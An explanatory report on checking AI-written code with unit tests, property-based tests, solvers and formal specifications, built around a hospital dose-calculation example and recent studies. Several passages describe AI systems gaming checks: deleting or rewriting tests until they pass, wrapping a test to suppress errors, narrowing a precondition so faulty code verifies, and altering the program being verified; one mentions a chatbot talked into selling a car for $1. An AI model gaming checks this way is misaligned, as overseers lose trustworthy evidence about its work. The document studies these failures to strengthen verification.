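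AI-written tests work best when somebody already knows what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) took 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects and gave the model Gemini 2.5 Flash each bug's description and the patch that fixed it. The model's tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the people who wrote the existing tests didn't know about the bugs. It does suggest that once a ward reports the 398 mg dose, an AI system can probably write a good test to stop that fault from returning. Across the wider study of 52 tasks, the AI-written and human-written tests had similar line coverage, at 88.5% and 84.8%, which is further evidence that coverage is a poor guide to which faults a suite will catch.

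### Wrong patches that pass and correct ones that fail

The best-known programming benchmarks for AI systems rely on unit tests, so their errors show what happens when tests are the only check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. An AI system writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the project's tests, including those the developers added when they fixed the issue. Those added tests were good enough to test the developers' own fix, but the benchmark uses them to check whether thousands of other patches are correct.

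Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025. They first had a model write new tests for each issue, then more tests for any lines related to the fix that had not yet run. Next, a model wrote plausible but wrong patches, and the researchers added tests to reject the ones that still passed. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

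One of the issues came from Django, a framework for building websites. The fix had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The benchmark's test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. Those patches fail if the password is a number. The text password hid the fault just as the cap of 400 did for the dose function. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Models optimised against tests have also passed them without solving the task.

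The 19.8% is an estimate of the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and it depends on the new tests being right. When the researchers inspected the tests by hand, they found that in 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests required details of the developers' own fix and could reject valid alternatives. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Without the 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

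The first new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Raising coverage increased the number only to 198, while adding tests against plausible wrong patches increased it to 251. The small gain from coverage fits the results of Hamidi and colleagues. The larger gain from plausible wrong patches does not, perhaps because such patches resemble a model's real mistakes more than one-symbol edits do. Yu and colleagues could also check their tests against the developers' correct fix, which a team with newly written code does not have.

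False rejections also arise when the expected result is wrong or arbitrary. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a C library function that should, according to its written description, return 0 when its input is of the wrong type. The developers' own version returns −1. Three models followed the description, so a test based on the developers' code would have marked them wrong.

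Many AI-written tests can be wrong. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026), models wrote tests for six existing Java projects. Nearly 20% of the tests didn't compile and almost 43% didn't pass. Those models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old. Shi and colleagues used newer models in their study, and about 4% of the outputs failed because an expected result contradicted the existing code, which the study treated as correct. The two studies used different code and counted failures differently, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

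A new test that fails on established code is probably wrong, but if an AI system wrote the code an hour ago, the fault could be in the code or the test, and someone has to check the requirement to find out which. Many test generators skip this check and repair or delete tests until everything passes. This is harmless when the error is a missing import, but if the model changes an expected dose from 395 to 398, it removes the one test that had found the fault. A team can let the AI system repair tests that don't compile, but a person should approve any change to an expected result.

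### What running the program adds to a proof

A proof about a program concerns a mathematical description of its code, while a test runs the compiled program on a particular machine with particular libraries and settings. Suppose the hospital moves the correct version of the dose function to an infusion pump that can't store whole numbers above 32,767. For a patient of 120 kg at 300 mg per kg, with a cap of 4,000 mg, the product is 36,000, which on many such machines would wrap round to −29,536. Since this is below the cap, the function would return a negative dose. A proof based on unlimited whole numbers would miss this error, but a single test on the pump using a heavy patient's weight would expose it.

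Running a change inside the whole system can also reveal damage outside the function being verified. Chong and colleagues had three models write patches for 212 small changes to eight open-source C projects, then built each patch into its project. Depending on the model, between 2 and 32 patches didn't compile. In one case, all three models used a function or data field that didn't exist in the project. Where the researchers could run the project's own tests, between 71.8% and 86.7% of the patches passed, and the failures included patches that had deleted unrelated code. A proof about the new function alone would not have revealed those deletions. The models were GPT-4o and two small open ones, so current systems may well do better.

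A test can also include equipment outside the software, and so detect the scale that reports pounds. A nurse puts a 10 kg reference weight on the scale and asks for a dose at 15 mg per kg, with a cap of 400 mg. The function receives 22 and returns 330 mg instead of 150 mg. This is a test of the whole system rather than a unit test, but it uses the same kind of oracle, a dose that someone worked out beforehand. The nurse would have to repeat the test whenever the ward replaced its scale.

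## Constraint checks and property-based tests

Unlike a unit test, a rule such as "the dose never exceeds the cap" doesn't require anyone to work out the correct answers beforehand, so a program can apply it to as many doses as the hospital likes. But a rule usually excludes only some wrong answers. The faulty function's dose of 398 mg passes the cap rule but fails a second rule, "the dose is a multiple of 5 mg".

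### Three uses of one rule

The hospital can apply both rules to every dose just before a nurse sees it:

```
d = dose(w, k, c)
if not (0 <= d <= c and d % 5 == 0):
    raise ValueError("dose withheld")
```

This is a runtime check. It examines the number the machine actually produced, so it would also stop the negative dose on the infusion pump. The patient still needs a dose, so the hospital must decide in advance who will calculate one when the check rejects the function's answer.

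Before release, the hospital can put the same rules in a property-based test. The test finds the fault before a patient is waiting, but only if it happens to generate an input that triggers the fault.

An SMT solver can check every input at once. A person or a tool writes the function as formulas and asks the solver for non-negative whole numbers w, k and c for which the result breaks a rule. For the faulty function, one answer is w = 1, k = 2 and c = 1, which gives a dose of 1 mg. For the correct version, no such numbers exist. That result applies to the formulas, so if they assume whole numbers of unlimited size, it doesn't cover the pump's fixed-size integers.

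None of these uses makes up for a weak rule. A function that always returns 0 mg satisfies both rules for every patient, and only a complete specification of the right dose would exclude it.

### Generating inputs and shrinking failures

In Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the test of the dose function looks like this:

```
@given(w=st.integers(0, 150), k=st.integers(0, 50),
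       c=st.integers(0, 2000))
def test_dose(w, k, c):
    d = dose(w, k, c)
    assert 0 <= d <= c
    assert d % 5 == 0
```

The first two lines describe the inputs to generate, and the last two give the rules. If the generator draws caps uniformly, about four in five inputs over the cap reveal the fault, because four in five caps are not multiples of 5. The chance that ten inputs over the cap all miss the fault is about 1 in 10 million.

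A poor generator may still never produce an input that exposes the fault. If it picks caps from a list of round numbers such as 100, 250 and 400, every dose will be a multiple of 5. If it keeps weights and rates at 10 or below and caps at 100 or above, no product will exceed the cap. A tester can guard against this by counting how many generated inputs fall into each group that the requirement treats differently.

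The first failure is often hard to read. Suppose the test fails on a weight of 83, a rate of 31 and a cap of 1,874. The tool then shrinks the failure by trying simpler inputs and keeping each change that still makes the test fail. It can lower the weight to 1, the rate to 2 and the cap to 1. Lowering any of the three further makes the test pass, so the tool reports these values. From them, a programmer can see that the function returned the cap without rounding it.

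Choosing the rule matters as much as choosing the inputs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of rule that suit many programs. Decoding an encoded file should return the original, and a fast version of a function should agree with a slow, simple one. A metamorphic property relates the results for two inputs, so it can be tested even when nobody knows the right answer for either. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x).

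For the dose function, a natural metamorphic property is that raising the cap never lowers the dose. The faulty function violates this property: for a patient of 57 kg at 7 mg per kg, it returns 398 mg with a cap of 398 mg but 395 mg with a cap of 399 mg. Random inputs would rarely reveal the violation, because the lower cap has to be between 1 and 3 mg below the product. Testing the rule about multiples of 5 finds the same fault almost immediately.

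### An AI agent that tests real libraries

Developers use property-based tests less than ordinary ones, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Maaz and colleagues therefore had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 look for them in 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and its documentation, proposed properties based on explicit claims in them, and wrote and ran the tests. It reviewed each failure before deciding whether to report a bug.

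The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50, drawn at random from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, so the distinction between a bug and a false alarm was not always clear. A stricter scoring method selected 21 reports, of which 18 were real bugs.

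One of the bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library with more than 500 million downloads a month. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values, sometimes returned negative ones. A function in another package was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. The agent found that bug by putting the chunks back together and comparing the result with the original. The developers of both packages accepted patches.

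Some reports were wrong because the rule was wrong. The agent reported a bug in a function that computes the date of Easter because the result wasn't a Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar. The developers replied that they had intended this. A passing test can also mislead. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by the same team, describes a test that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

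The study measured false alarms but not missed bugs, so it doesn't show how reliable a clean result is. Running the tool cost $5.56 per report. In the later phase, experts spent an average of an hour reviewing each bug, which probably cost far more. The libraries tested were established and had many users. Faults are likely to be more common in code an AI system has just written, so a larger share of failures should be real.

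### Types, ranges and assertions

A type check establishes only what kind of value an output is. A schema lists the fields a structured output must contain and their types. Together they would reject a prescription that has no cap, or one that gives the dose as the word "high", but they would accept a dose of 398. Some systems enforce such rules while the model is writing, by ruling out at each step any next word or symbol that would break the format. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this method, constrained decoding, viable for many syntax problems but leaves open how well it will work at scale.

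More expressive types can include a condition, such as "a whole number above zero". With ordinary types, a careful choice of units can sometimes enforce a condition too. If the dose function returned a whole number of 5 mg steps, it would return 79 for 395 mg and could not return 398 mg. It could still return the wrong number of steps.

Range rules set limits on a value, and consistency rules compare it with other data. A consistency rule could detect the scale that reports pounds. If a child weighed 10 kg last month and the scale now reports 22, a rule that flags any change above 20% would stop the calculation. It would also delay a correct dose for a patient who had lost more than 20% of their weight.

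An assertion is a rule in the code that the program checks each time it reaches that line. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give the example of a function that merges overlapping intervals. The function must first sort the intervals by starting point, but a faulty version sorts them by end point. An assertion after the sort, requiring each start to be no later than the next, fails where the program goes wrong. A check on the final output would show only that an error occurred somewhere.

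Many of the assertions that models write are useless. Le-Anh and colleagues had open models add assertions to correct solutions of 150 competitive-programming tasks, then ran the assertions on those solutions and on faulty variants. On average, assertions from the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, held in 63% of the correct runs that reached them and rejected 26% of the faulty variants. Some assertions were too strict and failed on correct programs, while others could never fail, such as one requiring a list to have a length of at least zero.

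Further training raised the two figures to 81% and 68%. The training examples included only assertions that held on every run of a correct program. If the researchers could also test an assertion on faulty variants of the program, it had to reject at least 90% of the variants. The Qwen models are several generations old, so current systems may do better without such training. A team may have no trusted version of newly written code, but it can still apply part of this filter by making faulty variants of the code and discarding any assertion that rejects none of them.

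### Plans and schedules that carry their own evidence

If an AI system's factory schedule satisfies all the inequalities, the schedule shows that the factory can meet the deadline, regardless of how the system found it. The program that checks the schedule, called a validator, can be short enough for one person to read in full.

Claims about the best plan need more evidence. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule that takes nine hours and claims that no schedule is shorter. The start times can show that the schedule takes nine hours, but not that it is the shortest. If one machine has nine hours of work, adding up its tasks proves that no schedule is shorter. If the busiest machine has only seven hours of work, a shorter schedule may exist, and a solver would have to search for one. A claim that no schedule can meet a deadline also needs other evidence, because there is no schedule to check.

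A validator can also help an AI system plan. When a schedule fails, the validator returns the inequality that the schedule broke, and the AI system tries again. Retrying is safer with a validator than with unit tests, because a correct validator checks the whole schedule against every stated rule, so it will catch any violation however many times the system tries. A schedule that passes may still break a rule that nobody wrote down, such as giving the operators a lunch break.

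### Access policies and agents' actions

An access policy determines who may do what in a computer system, and it can apply to far more requests than anyone could test. A solver can instead search for a request that a new policy allows and the old one did not. Suppose the hospital asks an AI system to let the night pharmacist read dose records, and the AI system writes a rule that allows every action on them. The solver could return "the night pharmacist deletes a record". A person then decides whether the hospital meant to allow that.

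People need this help even when a model explains the policy. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that models explained access control policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough. Their tool writes a readable summary of the requests a policy allows and measures how closely the summary matches the policy. If the match is too loose, the tool shows an exact description instead. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes.

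In *Return of the Theorem*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer (2026) argues for applying solver checks to everything an AI agent does. The agent should always write its whole plan first, as a program in a simple logical language, rather than act step by step on its own. A separate verifier should then check the program before anything runs. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. In his design, the dealer's business rules include a floor price for each model. The plan defines a set of possible deals, each with a customer, a car and a price, and the rules define the set of permitted deals. The verifier uses an SMT solver to look for a possible deal that isn't permitted. If there is one, the plan doesn't run, and the agent has to write a new one.

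The same search can look for data flowing from a keyboard to the web, or for a user who acts without permission. Meijer rejects Python for these plans because importing a file can change what any later line means, including how addition works. He rejects Lean as too complicated for most programmers and prefers a language in which the solver needs no help with proofs.

Meijer's scheme still requires trust in the business rules and in the software that translates the user's request into a formal specification, although he calls it watertight because nobody has to trust the model. A rule about prices, for example, would not stop an agent from selling a car at the floor price and adding ten years of free servicing. The talk presents a design but no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the verifier would block useful plans. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a related approach that uses checks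 verified in Lean to examine an agent's proposed calls to outside tools. According to the paper, such methods depend on how well someone has put the rules into formal language.

### Checking text against a written policy

A chatbot answers customers in ordinary language, so software must translate both the company's policy and the answer into logic before a solver can determine whether the answer follows from the policy. The solver's step is reliable, but a language model usually does the translation and can get it wrong.

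Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A model turns the policy document into a set of rules, M, which an expert can review once and use many times. For each answer, three models separately translate the facts in the conversation, P, and the claim, C. By default, the service continues only if all three translations agree. The solver then searches for values that satisfy M and P but make C false. If there are none, the claim is valid. If the claim could be true or false, the service returns an example of each.

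In their example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, any discount adds a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors may pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit. The solver found that this is wrong, because a senior who buys 15 credits pays about $35.34, compared with $35.75 without credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

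AWS advertises the service with a figure of 99%. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives no method for it, and the company was still claiming "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The evaluation by An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, shows how much depends on the definition. They ran the service three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents, using rules that no person had reviewed. These are some of the results:

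| Method | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model graders must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

The paper reports 99.4% "soundness" for the version with three translations, which accepted 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions. Those decisions include every rejection, so a service that accepted nothing would score 100%. For a customer who reads an accepted answer, it is more useful to know that 5.6% of accepted answers were wrong. The service also rejected 85% of the correct answers, and only 42.4% of its decisions were right. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lower for the service than for the language-model graders, but the difference is small enough to be chance,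 and the graders accepted twice as many correct answers.

An and colleagues defend the low acceptance rate by arguing that a false approval is far worse than a referral to a person. The service can also send its counterexamples back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself determined which answers were accepted, so this result doesn't show how many of the newly accepted answers were right. The researchers made the wrong answers in the main test by mechanically altering correct ones, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different.

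Human review of the translated rules seems to help. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised the number of correct answers accepted from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

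*The cure?* (2025) reports an outside test by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS. The test is too small to confirm or refute any of these rates, but it shows how sensitive the translation is. The service checked answers about an invented insurer that covers damage by vampires and zombies. In one run, it accepted the answer that a basic policy doesn't cover 51 zombies. In another, it found the same answer too ambiguous to translate. The printed questions differ by one word, "hold" in the first and "held" in the second. The service also marked as possible a policy covering 5 vampires and 10 zombies together, although the insurer's rules forbid keeping the two together and allow at most 4 vampires.

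A wrong translation can be hard to notice because the solver often gives the expected verdict anyway. If a policy allows "at most 400 mg" and a model translates this as d < 400, a dose of 395 mg passes under both the right rule and the wrong one. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such errors by comparing each translation with a trusted one. The solver searches for values that satisfy either one but not the other, which in this example would be 400. Among 950 translations by models, 260 gave the same verdict as the trusted version but had a different meaning. The researchers assembled this set to study such errors, so the figure is not an estimate of how often they occur.

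A trusted translation is rarely available for comparison. Singh and colleagues trained a model to recognise wrong translations without one, and it ranked a correct translation above a wrong one about 96% of the time. Translating the formula back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original did little better than guessing, at 58% on a smaller set. The trained model is still a language model, so it is better used to choose which translations a person should read than to accept them without review.

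A team can also test the two steps separately. AWS recommends checking the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with sample questions and answers. Disagreement between translations can also expose an unclear requirement. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, with settings that encouraged variation. If two translations of a requirement differ in meaning, a solver can produce a situation in which one permits what the other forbids, and an engineer can decide which was intended.

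## Writing a formal specification and checking that it says what was meant

The hospital's two rules are that a dose must be a multiple of 5 mg and must never exceed the cap. A function that always returns 0 mg satisfies both, so proving them for every patient would not show that anyone gets the right dose. A useful proof needs a postcondition that wrong programs can't satisfy. Someone also has to check that the postcondition matches the requirement, and a verifier can't do that alone because the requirement is in English.

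### The dose specification, one condition at a time

Neither rule includes the patient's weight. A function that always returns the cap, rounded down to a multiple of 5, satisfies them too. With a cap of 398 mg, it would give a newborn 395 mg.

Let m be the smaller of w × k and c. Replacing "at most the cap" with "at most m" protects the newborn, but returning 0 still passes. The requirement asks for the largest suitable multiple of 5, which means that another 5 mg would take the dose above m. The postcondition therefore needs three conditions on the dose d:

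- d is a multiple of 5
- d ≤ m
- m < d + 5

Only one dose can meet all three conditions. Suppose two doses did, d and a larger dose e. Both are multiples of 5, so e is at least d + 5. But m is less than d + 5, so e is greater than m, which breaks the condition that the dose be at most m. A valid dose always exists, namely m minus the remainder when m is divided by 5. The specification doesn't need to ban negative doses, because m is at least 0, so d must be greater than −5, and the smallest multiple of 5 greater than −5 is 0.

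Leaving out any one of the conditions lets a wrong function through:

| Condition left out | A wrong function that meets the other two |
|---|---|
| d is a multiple of 5 | The AI system's faulty function, which returns 398 |
| d ≤ m | One that adds 1,000 mg to every correct dose |
| m < d + 5 | One that always returns 0 |

In Dafny, `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition:

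```
function Min(a: int, b: int): int { if a < b then a else b }

method Dose(w: int, k: int, c: int) returns (d: int)
  requires w >= 0 && k >= 0 && c >= 0
  ensures d % 5 == 0
  ensures d <= Min(w * k, c)
  ensures Min(w * k, c) < d + 5
```

### What the dose specification leaves out

The specification only relates four numbers to each other. If the scale reports pounds, or the record holds another patient's weight, a function that meets the specification will calculate the dose from the wrong number. An extra precondition such as w ≤ 300 would exclude a typing error like 1,300, but it would accept the 22 that a scale in pounds reports for a 10 kg child.

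The three conditions also don't limit running time. Dafny checks that a function eventually finishes, but a function that took an hour to return the right dose would still satisfy them. A function that also wrote the patient's details to a public file would satisfy them too, if the language allowed it.

A formal specification can also faithfully reproduce a questionable requirement. For a 1 kg patient at 4 mg per kg, the only dose that meets the three conditions is 0 mg. The hospital may not have realised that its requirement implied this.

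An incomplete specification can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) starts by distinguishing specifications from verification, then argues for writing formal conditions where a requirement is most likely to be misread and going further only where reliability demands it. In the dose function, readers are most likely to misread whether rounding applies after the cap. The single condition that d is a multiple of 5 settles this, and the faulty function fails it.

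### Verified programs with little to verify

Researchers call a specification vacuous when it is so weak that plainly wrong programs satisfy it. An experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, in which Dafny accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at HumanEval problems, shows that many specifications can be vacuous even when the acceptance rate is high. They reproduced a method in which a model writes each program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. The example in the method's prompt states only a few expected results. Dafny assumes during verification that the program produces these results, and checks them only when the program runs.

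Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not refer to anything in the separate specification file, and 1.9% had one that did. On two harder benchmarks, about one in ten accepted programs had a postcondition, but fewer than 3% had one that referred to the separate file.

The 1.9% figure is easy to misread because it comes from an automatic search for a name from the specification file, and the other team never said its method would use such names. The search rejects a postcondition that states the right answer directly, such as "the result is twice x", but accepts a named condition that is always true. The 94.7% figure is better evidence of the problem because it doesn't depend on this naming convention.

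Vempaty and colleagues built their own system so that every verified component passes the search, then measured how often its programs were still wrong. Seven AI agents plan, specify, write and prove the code. On two benchmarks of Rust programs, the results were:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
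| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A weak specification is the obvious explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore satisfies it. According to the paper, some of the 353 failures could have other causes, such as the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that runs the tests, or a wrong expected result.

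A verified program can pass hidden tests and still have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed separate checks of their preconditions and postconditions. The other programs' specifications failed at least one check, so their proofs gave less assurance than the word "verified" suggests.

The researchers have a stake in these comparisons because they built the system, and two of them work at Emergence AI, which released MBPP-Rust alongside the paper. A measure that their system passes by design, and that a rival method was never built to pass, favours them. The 11.5% and 14.8% figures are more credible because they count against the researchers' own system. All the main results come from one model family, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

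### Trivial programs and worked examples

The easiest way to test a specification is to check whether a trivial program satisfies it. For a function that returns a number, the tester can try returning 0, the input, or the largest value allowed. For one that returns a list, the tester can try the empty list. If the verifier accepts any of these, the specification needs another condition. This test takes minutes and can be done before the real program is written.

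The next step is to test the specification on worked examples, including wrong answers. Wrong answers close to the right one are much better tests than absurd ones. With inputs (40, 15, 398), the dose specification correctly accepts 395 and rejects 398, which is not a multiple of 5; 400, which is above m; and 390, which leaves room for another 5 mg.

Dafny can check some of these examples without running any code. When one method calls another, Dafny reasons only from the called method's specification, not its body. A test can therefore call `Dose(40, 15, 398)` and ask Dafny to prove that the result is 395. The proof succeeds with the full specification but fails without the condition `m < d + 5`, even if the code is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such tests are effective at revealing incomplete postconditions.

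Preconditions need examples too. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds, and illustrate them with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number is absent:

| The specification should | Mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Accept every valid input | Requiring each element to exceed the last, which excludes lists with repeats |
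| Reject invalid inputs | Allowing unsorted lists |
| Accept every right output | Forgetting that −1 can be right |
| Reject wrong outputs | Allowing any position of the number, not just the first |

Agarwal and colleagues asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and turned each specification into code that could run on examples. The examples included "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models scored 51.1% to 57.8%. Agents often failed to specify a problem correctly even when they could write a correct program for it. The hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed.

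The study also tried using a language model to judge the specifications, but it missed 26% of the failures that the examples caught. Measured success fell steadily as the researchers added more examples, so some of the specifications that still passed are probably wrong too.

Specifications for Java programs show the same weaknesses. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. The postcondition is too weak. It requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass, and it allows any result for a capital letter. The precondition is too strong and excludes valid characters such as "+" and "~". The verifier accepted the specification despite these faults.

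Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them from language models and a few from older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in more than half of those cases the output was the original program with no specification added. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, usually the body of the method, so the verifier had checked different code.

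They then tested each specification on five correct outputs per method and several incorrect ones. Only 35.6% of the specifications both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the incorrect ones. This measure is rough. Two human raters reached the same overall verdict on 67 of 100 specifications, and most of the disagreements involved preconditions that were too strict. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

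Newer coding agents wrote better specifications when they were given these scores while they worked. On tests the agents never saw, the share of tasks for which OpenAI's Codex met the standard rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, and the share of its specifications that passed verification on the first benchmark fell from 86% to 74%. That drop doesn't necessarily mean its specifications got worse, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

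### Preconditions that exclude too much

Adding `requires c % 5 == 0` to the dose specification makes the AI system's original function satisfy it, because the new precondition excludes the only caps for which the function fails, those that are not multiples of 5. For an AI system trying to get its code past the verifier, this change may be easier than fixing the code. The hospital would then have a valid proof and still give 398 mg to the 40 kg patient, because nothing stops the ward's software from passing in a cap of 398.

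In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition and every program passes. This happened repeatedly with Houdini, an older tool in the study by Misu and colleagues. Houdini generates many candidate conditions from templates and removes those the verifier can disprove. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of any method, at 94.2% on one benchmark, but only 2% of its specifications there met the standard for postconditions. Among its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

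Checking outputs alone can miss a precondition that wrongly rejects valid inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. They built it as a demonstration, so it does not show how often models make this mistake.

A tester can check for an impossible precondition by having the verifier try to prove "false" at the start of the function. If the proof succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself. If it fails, the precondition is probably satisfiable, but a valid input that meets it is firmer evidence. To catch a precondition that can be met but is too strict, the tester should list the inputs the program will really receive, including awkward ones such as a cap of 398, and confirm that the precondition accepts each.

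### Mutants and second answers

Once a correct program exists, a team can change it slightly and use the verifier to check this mutant against the same specification. Mutants that pass reveal weak specifications, just as surviving mutants revealed weak tests in the unit-test section. For example, a mutant of the correct dose function might round down to a multiple of 10 and return 390 instead of 395. If the specification lacks the condition m < d + 5, the verifier accepts the mutant. Running both programs on the same inputs then shows whether their outputs differ.

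A high rejection count can mislead, because a verifier may fail on a mutant for unrelated reasons. Misu and colleagues examined an existing mutation score for Java specifications and found that only 27% of its rejections occurred because a postcondition ruled out the mutant's result. Timeouts and other verification failures accounted for the rest, and even an empty specification scored above zero.

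A more direct approach is to check whether the specification allows two different answers for the same input. For the rule "a multiple of 5 and at most m", a solver can return w = 1, k = 5 and c = 5, where both 0 and 5 pass. For the full dose specification, it finds no such case. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for Dafny. The tool writes a small test that calls a method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Since Dafny uses only the method's specification to reason about the calls, the proof succeeds only if the specification fixes the answer. If the proof fails, the tool looks for a mutant that passes verification and an input on which the mutant gives a different result from the original.

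One of their examples is a method that calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole method with one line that returned 0, and Dafny accepted it. The original method returns 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1.

Silva and colleagues applied the test to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had a specification that allowed more than one answer. The benchmarks' own labels were often wrong. In one part of the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled as fixing a single answer allowed more than one. In the smaller benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, 19 specifications labelled strong also allowed more than one answer.

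Expert verification projects have had the same trouble. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system with a Dafny proof. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When other researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the altered system still passed verification. If those requests had been orders for a drug, a patient could have received the same dose twice.

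Some specifications should allow more than one answer. A specification for delivery routes, for example, should accept any route that meets the constraints, because requiring one particular route would reject other good ones. The test also misses a specification that allows only the wrong answer. If the dose specification rounded up instead of down, it would still allow exactly one dose for every patient.

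### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

The faulty dose function exactly satisfies a specification that sets the dose to the cap if the product exceeds the cap, and otherwise to the product rounded down to a multiple of 5. A model that reads the code while writing the specification could easily produce this. The specification allows only one answer for each input, excludes no valid input and rejects most mutants of the code, but it describes the faulty function instead of the intended one.

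In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests, each with its requirement, and asked for a specification for each program. They didn't tell the models that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should have made verification fail, because the program didn't meet its requirement.

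Each model, including GPT-5.5, wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid, failed verification for the wrong reasons, or were too complicated to classify. The verifier accepted the faulty program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts. The researchers attributed 111 of these cases to specifications that repeated the program's mistake and 74 to specifications that were too weak to rule it out.

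The verifier accepted 6.8% of the incorrect programs and only 18.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 80% of a team's programs were correct, about 8% of the programs the verifier accepted would be wrong. The classification of each specification relied on at most 40 tests, and the classifications agreed only moderately with human judgement. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have hurt their results.

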